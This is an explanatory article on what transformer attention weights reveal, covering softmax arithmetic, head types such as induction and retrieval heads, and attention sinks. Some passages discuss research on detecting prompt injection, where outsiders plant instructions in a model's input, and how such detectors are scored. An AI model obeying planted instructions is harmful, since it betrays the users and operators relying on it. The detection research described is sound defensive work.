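# What attention weights in transformers reveal about inputs, training data and behaviour

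## What is an attention weight, and who can see it?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as text, by letting each position draw on information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from it. The operation that carries information between positions is called attention. Each time it runs, it produces numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights, that set how much one position draws on another.

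Attention weights look like a record of what the model used, so people have wanted to read them from the start. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) printed some and mentioned as a "side benefit" that attention could make models easier to interpret. Researchers have since read attention weights to work out how models function. Others have tried to use them to reconstruct private inputs, find out what a model was trained on, or detect when a model obeys an instruction it should have ignored. How far these uses can succeed depends first on what the weights are and who can access them.

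### From text to a table of weights

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector between two layers is called its hidden state. In a standard layer, an attention step mixes information across tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. Any information a hidden state contains about other tokens therefore came through attention.

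Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head has its own three matrices, learned in training. Multiplying a token's hidden state by these matrices gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares one token's query with the keys of the others to set the weights, then uses those weights to average the values.

The match is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ for the length of a query, the whole computation is

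$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

Softmax works on one row at a time. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total over the row, so every weight lies between 0 and 1 and each row sums to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient for training.

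The table $A$ is the head's attention pattern for this input. Row $i$ of $A$ lists how much token $i$ draws on each token, and row $i$ of $AV$ is the average of the value vectors with those weights. The layer then joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the hidden state.

Models that write text from left to right learn to predict later tokens, so each token is allowed to attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The program sets the scores of all later tokens to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. The nonzero weights therefore form a triangle, with one in the first row, two in the second, and so on. The single weight in the first row is always 1, so it carries no information about the text. Encoder models such as BERT, which many early studies of attention examined, don't have this restriction, so their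 tokens attend in both directions.

### One row by hand

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the third token's query scores 2 against the first token's key, 1 against the second's and 0 against its own, after division by $\sqrt{d}$.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| $e^{\text{score}}$ | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1.000 | 11.107 |
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.000 |

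The head's output for the third token is $0.665\,v_1 + 0.245\,v_2 + 0.090\,v_3$, where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the three value vectors.

Adding 5 to all three scores makes them 7, 6 and 5. Each exponential grows by the same factor, $e^5$ or about 148, and so does their total. The factor cancels in the division, so the weights stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding any other constant would also leave them unchanged. Programmers use this to prevent overflow by subtracting the largest score in the row from every score before taking exponentials.

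The weights therefore contain less information than the scores. The ratio of two weights in a row gives the difference between their scores ($0.665/0.245$ is about 2.72, or $e^1$, so the scores differ by 1), but the row doesn't show whether the scores were high or low overall. A row of excellent matches and a row of poor ones can have identical weights, since both must sum to 1. This constraint is also relevant to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their content.

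### Attention weights are not parameters

In machine learning, "weights" also commonly means a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download the parameters of an "open-weight" model. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are parameters, and people loosely call these matrices "attention weights" as well.

A model's learned parameters are fixed once training ends and are the same for every text. In the base model of 2017, the matrix that produces one head's queries has 512 × 64 entries, or 32,768 numbers. The model computes an attention pattern only when it processes a text. A ten-token sentence gives a 10 × 10 table, a thousand-token document gives a table with a million entries, and a different document of the same length gives different entries. The file that someone downloads to run an open-weight model therefore contains no attention weights in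 this sense.

A model's parameters and a text together determine the attention weights, so anyone who has both can compute the tables of weights. Each table therefore holds information about the model's training only indirectly, through how the trained matrices process one particular text.

### How many tables there are

A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer yields $L \times H$ tables for each input. Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 28 layers with 12 query heads each, according to the specifications in *Keyless Attention* (2026), so it yields 336 tables. The 12 heads in each layer share two sets of keys and values to save memory, but each head has its own queries and so produces its own table. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026), which examines three small models that share keys and values in this way, confirms that the tables the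 software returns belong to the query heads. One of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, has 16 layers of 32 heads and so yields 512 tables. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Singh (2026) refers to thousands of heads in *Not All Attention Is Equal*.

The number of entries in each table grows with the square of the text's length. At 2,048 tokens, each table has about 4.2 million entries, nearly half of them zeros above the diagonal, and the 336 tables of Qwen2-1.5B have 1.4 billion in total. At 128,000 tokens, a length that several commercial systems accept, a single head's table has more than 16 billion entries. This is too much data to inspect by eye, so studies pick out a few heads or reduce each table to a summary, such as the share of weight that falls on a given passage.

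Some recent models have fewer tables than their size suggests because they are hybrids, in which only some layers use full attention. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April 2026, describes 40 layers in repeating groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer with 16 query heads. The preceding model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has the same layout. A Gated DeltaNet layer updates a fixed-size running summary token by token instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, so it has no softmax row to read. The full-attention layers are numbers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39, counting from zero. These ten layers give 160 tables, whereas 40 full-attention layers with as many heads would give 640.

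In a hybrid, tokens also exchange information in the other thirty layers, and no attention pattern records that exchange. Attention weights therefore don't cover all the information a token receives from its neighbours, as they do in a standard transformer. Sliding-window layers, which many models also use, are a milder case because they do have attention weights, but only for a stretch of recent tokens.

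### Who can see them

Reading attention weights requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read a model's parameters and internal values as well as its output. Customers of closed commercial models do not have this access. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most providers have restricted their interfaces so that users see at most the generated text and the log-probability of each token in it. Most providers also do not publish their architectures, so their users do not even know how many attention heads a model has.

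The company that runs the closed model can see everything, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) studies detectors for prompt injection, which is when an outsider plants instructions in a model's input. It describes white-box access as stronger than what a monitor on an API would have, but realistic for an operator who deploys an open-weight model. Someone who runs a private copy of an open model can see the tables for their own texts, but not for texts that other people send to a copy hosted elsewhere.

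The published evidence therefore leans heavily on open models, often small ones. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) used five models of roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Gupta and Tembey used two, with 35 and 26 billion parameters, and call both relatively small. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a finding also holds for the largest closed systems.

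### What it costs to keep them

Access alone is not quite enough to see attention weights, because most modern software never stores the tables. The textbook method writes the full table of scores to the graphics processor's main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the result, and reads that back to average the values. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed these slow transfers by working through the table in small blocks that fit into the chip's much faster local memory.

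A softmax needs the total of the entire row, but a block contains only part of it. FlashAttention therefore keeps two running numbers per row, the largest score so far and the sum of exponentials so far, and rescales the partial output whenever they change. If the first block of the worked row holds the scores 2 and 1, their exponentials relative to the maximum of 2 are 1 and 0.368. These sum to 1.368, so the first token provisionally gets a weight of 0.731. The second block holds the score 0, which adds 0.135 and raises the sum to 1.503. Rescaling then lowers the first token's weight to the correct 0.665. The final output is exact. The program never stores the finished table in main memory, and it recomputes the weights block by block when training needs them again.

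Dao and colleagues timed one forward and backward pass of attention in GPT-2 medium, an older language model, at 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention did slightly more arithmetic than the standard method but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Given these gains, operators have little reason to run anything else. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a documentation page for the widely used Transformers library, lists several such optimised implementations alongside the basic "eager" one, which, unlike them, builds the full matrix. When Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors that read a model's internals, they had to switch to eager attention for the one that needs attention weights, because the optimised code does not return them.

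Kawasaki and Lee measured how the switch affects memory and running time. At 2,048 tokens, peak memory rose from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB, while running time changed by only a few milliseconds. A rival method that keeps hidden states instead needed 2.2 GB. The extra memory rises steeply with the length of the text. If the extra 7.9 GB consists mainly of tables, a text four times as long would need about sixteen times as much extra memory, or some 126 GB. Memory limits confined Kawasaki and Lee to two parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark of realistic tasks for AI agents, so their evidence from it is limited to 51 test cases.

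Their detectors use only the last token's row, which has 2,048 numbers per head, compared with 4.2 million in the full pattern. A program that computed only that row would avoid most of this overhead, but they leave that for later work. Methods that need the full pattern can't use this shortcut.

### How to read a detector's score

Many results on attention weights concern detectors, which are programs that turn the weights into a score meant to be higher for one kind of text (say, texts with a planted instruction) than for another. The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic), the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose three texts with planted instructions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean texts score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair a planted text with a clean one, and the planted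 text scores higher in 11 of them (all but 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones.

Someone who deploys a detector must also choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that set off the alarm, and the true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that do. Studies often fix the false-positive rate and report the true-positive rate. In the example, the threshold must be at least 0.7 to avoid any false positives. At 0.7, the detector catches two of the three planted texts, a true-positive rate of 67%. If one false alarm among the four clean texts is acceptable (a false-positive rate of 25%), the threshold can drop to just under 0.4, and the detector catches all three.

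The two measures can differ sharply. If a test has 100 planted and 100 clean texts, and one clean text scores highest of all while every planted text beats the other 99, the AUROC is 0.99, yet the detector catches nothing at a false-positive rate of 0%. Low false-positive rates are often the ones that matter, because a filter that checks a million harmless texts a day at a rate of 1% raises 10,000 false alarms. They are also hard to measure, because with 50 negative cases in a test set the smallest observable rate above zero is 2%. Supporting a claim about a rate of 0.1% takes at least 1,000 negative cases.

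## What patterns do attention heads form, and what are they for?

Many attention heads follow much the same pattern across texts. One head may put most of its weight on the preceding token whatever the sentence is about, while another connects verbs to their objects. Researchers have named the recurring types and tried to work out what each contributes. An attention pattern alone doesn't show whether the output depends on the head, so researchers usually use ablation, which means switching off or overwriting part of the model and measuring what changes.

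### Positional heads

The simplest heads attend to a fixed relative position. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and averaged the weights of each of its 144 heads. Four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five did so on the next one. The table of a previous-token head has a line of large weights directly below the diagonal.

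Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found similar heads in translation models and then removed heads to see which ones mattered. They worked mainly on the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbour, either the word before or the word after, at least 90% of the time. To remove heads, they multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number that training could push to 0 or 1, and resumed training with a penalty on open gates. On one English–Russian data set, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, by only 0.15 points. Positional heads and heads that follow grammatical relations were the last to be removed.

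The other 38 heads may have done useful work before they were pruned, because the encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over from them. Some did take over work. When few heads remained, positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Heads that are later pruned also seem to help a model learn. A model pruned to 26 of the 144 heads in its encoder and decoder scored 28.90 BLEU, while one trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41.

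### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark and colleagues tested whether individual attention heads track grammatical relations. For each word in a collection of Wall Street Journal sentences, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction and compared it with a standard grammatical analysis. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, with the best distance chosen for each relation.

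| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Fixed distance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "cat") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

A head's high accuracy can mean little if a simple guess does nearly as well. One head links particles, such as the "up" in "give up", to their verbs 99.1% of the time, but always guessing the word to the left is right 91.4% of the time. For direct objects, guessing the word at any fixed distance is far less accurate than the best head.

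No single head parses whole sentences well. A small classifier that combined the weights of all 144 heads with information about the words found 77% of the grammatical links, so grammatical information is spread over many heads. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) also found that some heads in BERT and the related model RoBERTa specialise in one relation, but none does much better than a trivial baseline on all of them.

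Grammatical heads are also hard to distinguish from positional ones. In English, a verb often comes right after its subject, so a head that always attends to the next word will often link a subject to its verb without any sensitivity to grammar. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) applied a separate statistical test for each role to BERT's heads, and a head could pass several. On average across four tasks, 71% of the heads that passed as grammatical also passed as local heads, which favour nearby words.

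Later work on text-generating language models also found that relations and heads don't match one to one. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) found about 5 to 15 frequently active heads for each relation, with some heads serving several relations. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports similar results for two newer small models, EuroLLM 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Some of their heads specialise, but a head can attend to several relations, or improve translation when the experimenters adjust its attention to any of several relations. The method can only find relations that someone has annotated in advance, so a head may well have other uses that it misses.

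### Induction heads, step by step

In models that generate text from left to right, the best-studied type of attention head is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues discovered these heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

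Suppose a model has read "Ada Lovelace met Babbage. Ada" and must predict the next token. For simplicity, let each word be one token and let a special marker open the text. The induction head should attend from the last "Ada" to "Lovelace". But "Lovelace" has nothing in common with "Ada", so a head that merely searched for the same token would land on the first "Ada", one place too early. Two heads in different layers solve this together:

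1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The hidden state at "Lovelace" now also records that "Ada" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information. The key at "Lovelace" therefore stands for "preceded by Ada".
3. The query at the last "Ada" stands for "Ada", so it matches the key at "Lovelace".
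4. The value at "Lovelace" carries the identity of the token itself. The head copies it to the last position, where it raises the logit of "Lovelace". A logit is the score that a model gives each token in its vocabulary before it converts the scores into probabilities.

If the match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the induction head's last row looks like this:

| Position | Token | Preceding token, as copied by the earlier head | Score | Weight |
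|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | 0 | 0.006 |
| 2 | Ada | start marker | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | Lovelace | Ada | 5 | 0.961 |
| 4 | met | Lovelace | 0 | 0.006 |
| 5 | Babbage | met | 0 | 0.006 |
| 6 | . | Babbage | 0 | 0.006 |
| 7 | Ada | . | 0 | 0.006 |

If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, and the head typically attends to the first token (an attention sink) and does nothing. Elhage and colleagues later corrected their account after fixing a software bug. Two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so real induction heads can use more context than this minimal version. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes a relatively simple structure in the parameters that implement the mechanism in two-layer models.

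The previous-token head's attention pattern shows routine attention to neighbouring tokens, but not that the induction head depends on that head's output. The induction head's pattern is far more informative, but it also doesn't show how the head selects the token it attends to.

### What induction heads contribute

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the idea into a test that works on models of any size. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. A head counts as an induction head if, during the copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first sequence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on phrases learned in training.

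"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The paper measures in-context learning as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of this improvement. Another experiment let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, so that induction no longer needed two layers. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, then acquired it. The paper has no ablations for its large models and describes the evidence there as correlational.

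*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on predicting artificial token sequences with all their induction heads switched off. The two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest became much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect in any of the models. These sequences can only be learned from the context, so induction heads matter more in this test than they would for ordinary prose.

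*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type of induction head, which copies whole words rather than single tokens. These concept-level induction heads attend to the ends of words that span several tokens. They support tasks such as translating single words, whereas copying nonsense requires the token-level heads. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

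*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) challenges the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models. It compares them with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate (say, giving the opposite of a word), and concludes from ablations that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. The two sets of heads overlap little, and function-vector heads sit slightly deeper in the model. But function-vector heads also have fairly high induction scores, so the two types aren't cleanly separate. Part of the disagreement may come from how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues used the fall in prediction error over long texts rather than success at tasks given by example. Induction heads clearly matter for repeating earlier material, but the broader claim looks weaker than it did in 2022.

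### Heads with several jobs

A head that passes the induction test can also do other things. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends from a word in a translated sentence to the matching next word in the original. On repeated random tokens, it scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Another head attended to earlier examples of the same abstract category, so from "January bird" it attended to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". Both heads may be doing a looser form of induction, in which the earlier token only has to be similar to the current one.

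In other cases the jobs have less in common. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that promotes the next item in a series, such as "Second" after "First". The same head also promotes acronyms, so after "the First Limited Corporation" it could favour either "Second" or "FLC". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the attention output of GPT-2 small into many features and examined the ten most closely tied to each head. The features formed a single theme for only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. The paper also built test sets for two tasks that one head was suspected of doing. Ablating that head reduced performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

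An attention head's name often reflects the test used to find it. If ablating an "induction head" makes a translation worse, the translation didn't necessarily depend on induction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation shows that a head is important but not what function it serves. It adds that each head appears to serve more functions in larger models.

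Finding the same heads in different tasks can also indicate that the tasks share a mechanism. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looked for the heads behind contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets shared a core of heads that also worked for other relations.

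### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Most of the evidence so far concerns one or two heads at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a whole task through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

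The researchers worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but along one chosen route from a head they substituted the output that the head had produced for the same sentence with three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" shrank, the head mattered through that route. They found 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
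|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
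| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | varies | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are off |

Name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary", so we cannot distinguish them by their attention patterns. They have opposite effects because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, a head's queries and keys alone determine its pattern, while its value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Two heads can each give "Mary" a weight of 0.6, and one can raise the logit for "Mary" while the other lowers it.

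Wang and colleagues checked this by feeding names directly through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to nothing else. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the negative heads' output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time.

The attention patterns of the induction heads in this circuit are also misleading. The heads attend from the second "John" to "went", as induction heads usually do, but the circuit uses their output to mark the position of the first "John" rather than to predict "went". The S-inhibition heads pass on this position along with the name. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports a regression in which position has more than twice the influence of the name (coefficients of 2.31 and 0.99).

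On this account, GPT-2 rejects names that occur twice, so mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated Mary's name, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Repeating John's name in the extra sentence caused no such errors.

A very small model shows why indirect object identification needs several heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained a model with a single head on a simplified version of the task. The model learned to answer with one of the two names in the prompt but gave each a probability of about 0.5, because its head could not both copy names and work out which one to copy.

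It is less clear how far the circuit carries over to large models. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the names. *Test, then Route* (2026) located ten name-moving heads in Gemma-3-4B. Three of them also help the model follow if-then rules in the prompt, so these three appear to be part of a general mechanism for producing answers. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites evidence that circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate.

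### Backup heads

The logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers at once, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the researchers selected the eight strongest as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like weak name movers, while the others had attended to both names equally or mainly to the subject. This ablation alone would make the name movers seem almost irrelevant, although they normally contribute most to the answer.

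*Copy Suppression* (2023) shows that the recovery after name mover heads are ablated has two sources. Backup heads attend more to the correct name, which raises its logit. Negative heads, which normally lower that logit, attend to the name less and so lower it less.

Wang and colleagues left open whether such compensation occurs beyond their special case. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) showed that it does by ablating individual heads in Pythia-1B, an open model, and measuring the effects over a million tokens of its training data. If a head directly adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.6, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.4. Ablating many of the heads in the later layers led to this kind of partial repair.

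Backups also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. The 26 heads on their own preserve 87% of GPT-2's logit difference, but the full model must contain other relevant parts. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. After the worst group was removed, the logit differences of the two were 3.09 apart, almost as much as GPT-2's original logit difference of 3.56.

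### Retrieval heads

Copying also matters when the answer lies somewhere in a long document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a needle-in-a-haystack test to search for the heads that do this copying. They hid a sentence (the needle) in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. A head counts as copying a token when its largest attention weight falls on that token in the needle and the model writes the same token next. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9.

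Each head's score is an average over about 600 tests per model, with needles at different depths in texts of different lengths. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero. The strongest heads, such as 12 in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, were active in every test. Weaker heads picked up only certain phrases.

Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. When the researchers masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the weaker ones still retrieved fragments. Asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco, a model might then mention the sandwich but omit the park where one should eat it. When more heads were masked, the model gave fluent but invented answers. A small ablation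 would therefore again have understated what these heads do as a group.

Retrieval heads also matter outside the artificial test. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions about recent news articles, masking these heads lowered its score by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another. Masking also harmed step-by-step reasoning, for which the model must look back at the question and its own earlier steps. It did little harm to answers that the model gave directly from its own knowledge.

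The retrieval score counts only verbatim copying. A head that retrieves a fact the model then puts in different words would score zero, however much the answer depended on it. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving how models use long texts, therefore uses query-focused retrieval heads instead. Researchers select these by how much attention there is between a question and its context in realistic tasks, and *DySCO* uses them because they generalise well across subjects. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which also aims to improve models on long texts, keeps the copying score. "Retrieval head" can therefore refer to different heads in different papers, even if both study the same model.

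## Why can a large attention weight mean little?

You can't infer the direction of a head's effect from an attention weight, as GPT-2's name movers and negative name movers show. The weight is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. The vector it multiplies may be tiny, or the text may contain nothing that the head responds to. After a few layers, the position that receives the weight may hold more information about other words than about its own. In a long text, very different weights could have given the same output.

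### Long and short value vectors

The weighted sum of value vectors and the learned matrix that the layer applies to it are both linear steps, so we can apply the matrix to each value vector first and call the result $f(x_j)$ for token $j$. The head's output for token $i$ is then

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Token $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, whose length is the weight times the length of $f(x_j)$. Suppose a row covers three tokens:

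| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Token A gets 90% of the attention but contributes less than a fifth as much as token B.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales, an approach often called value-weighted attention. This correction matters in BERT because the vectors vary in length. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Averaged over all heads, the standard deviation was 22% of the mean.

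The gap between weight and contribution is largest for the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Clark and colleagues found that many heads put a great deal of weight on separators, although changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suspected that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more weight a separator receives, the shorter its vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancel and the separator contributes little. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. Their weights don't systematically overstate their contribution, but they still leave out the vector, which also determines how much a token contributes.

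BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which someone looking only at the weights would miss. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), but the weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06).

Attention weights in translation can be checked against word pairs that people have matched by hand. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German–English model five times and took the source word with the largest weight, or the largest contribution, as the model's match. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% for the weights and 25.0% for the contributions, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, an established word-alignment program. The gain from including the vectors is modest, given that the error rate for the weights varied by several points between training runs. The step at which the researchers measured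 the match made a larger difference. The 25.0% comes from the step at which the model reads an English word it has already written. At the step at which the model produces the word, the best layer's error rate was 41.4%.

Value-weighted attention measures the length of each contribution but ignores its direction, so two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions both look important even though they cancel. It also doesn't account for anything after the attention step, where a short vector may still matter if later layers respond strongly to its direction.

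### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are an early example of attention sinks. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and traced the sinks to the softmax. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero. If all scores are equal, the head outputs the average of all the value vectors, whether or not that is useful. To output almost nothing, it needs a token whose key matches nearly every query and whose value vector is close to zero.

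If the first of 1,000 tokens scores 10 and the others score 0, the first token's weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+999)$. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, that weight is 0.957, and the other 999 tokens share the remaining 0.043. The head multiplies each weight by the token's value vector, so if the first token's value vector is very short, the head's output is close to zero despite the large weight. The first token is well suited to absorbing attention in this way because every later token can attend to it.

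Xiao and colleagues came across sinks while trying to run language models on endless text with limited memory. The obvious method is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. With this method, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Keeping the first four tokens as well as the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content mattered little. The softmax explains why removing the first tokens does so much damage. In the row of 1,000 tokens, deleting the first one removes 96% of the total in the denominator, so every other weight grows about 23-fold.

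*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token an average weight above 0.3 in texts of 64 tokens. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. Even a model with 14 million parameters had sinks. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's key and value vectors are both much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still gets a high score because its key points in a direction much closer to that of the queries.

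To test this account, Gu and colleagues trained small models in which each head had an extra key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. In the unmodified model, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. With the extra key, none did, and 73% had one on the extra key, while prediction error stayed practically the same. When the extra key had a long value vector, the sinks moved back to the first token. The heads evidently need a key that can take weight without adding anything to the output.

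The requirement that weights sum to 1 also contributes to sinks. Gu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters in which the weight on one token doesn't depend on the scores of the others. The share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, and predictions were slightly worse (a loss of 3.10 instead of 3.07). They left open whether sinks help a model perform its tasks.

### Why sinks can be useful

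Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that large attention weights on the first token help the model by preventing what they call over-mixing. Each attention step averages information across tokens. Over many layers and long texts, repeated averaging can make the hidden states of different tokens so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a token with a short value vector leaves the hidden states almost unchanged.

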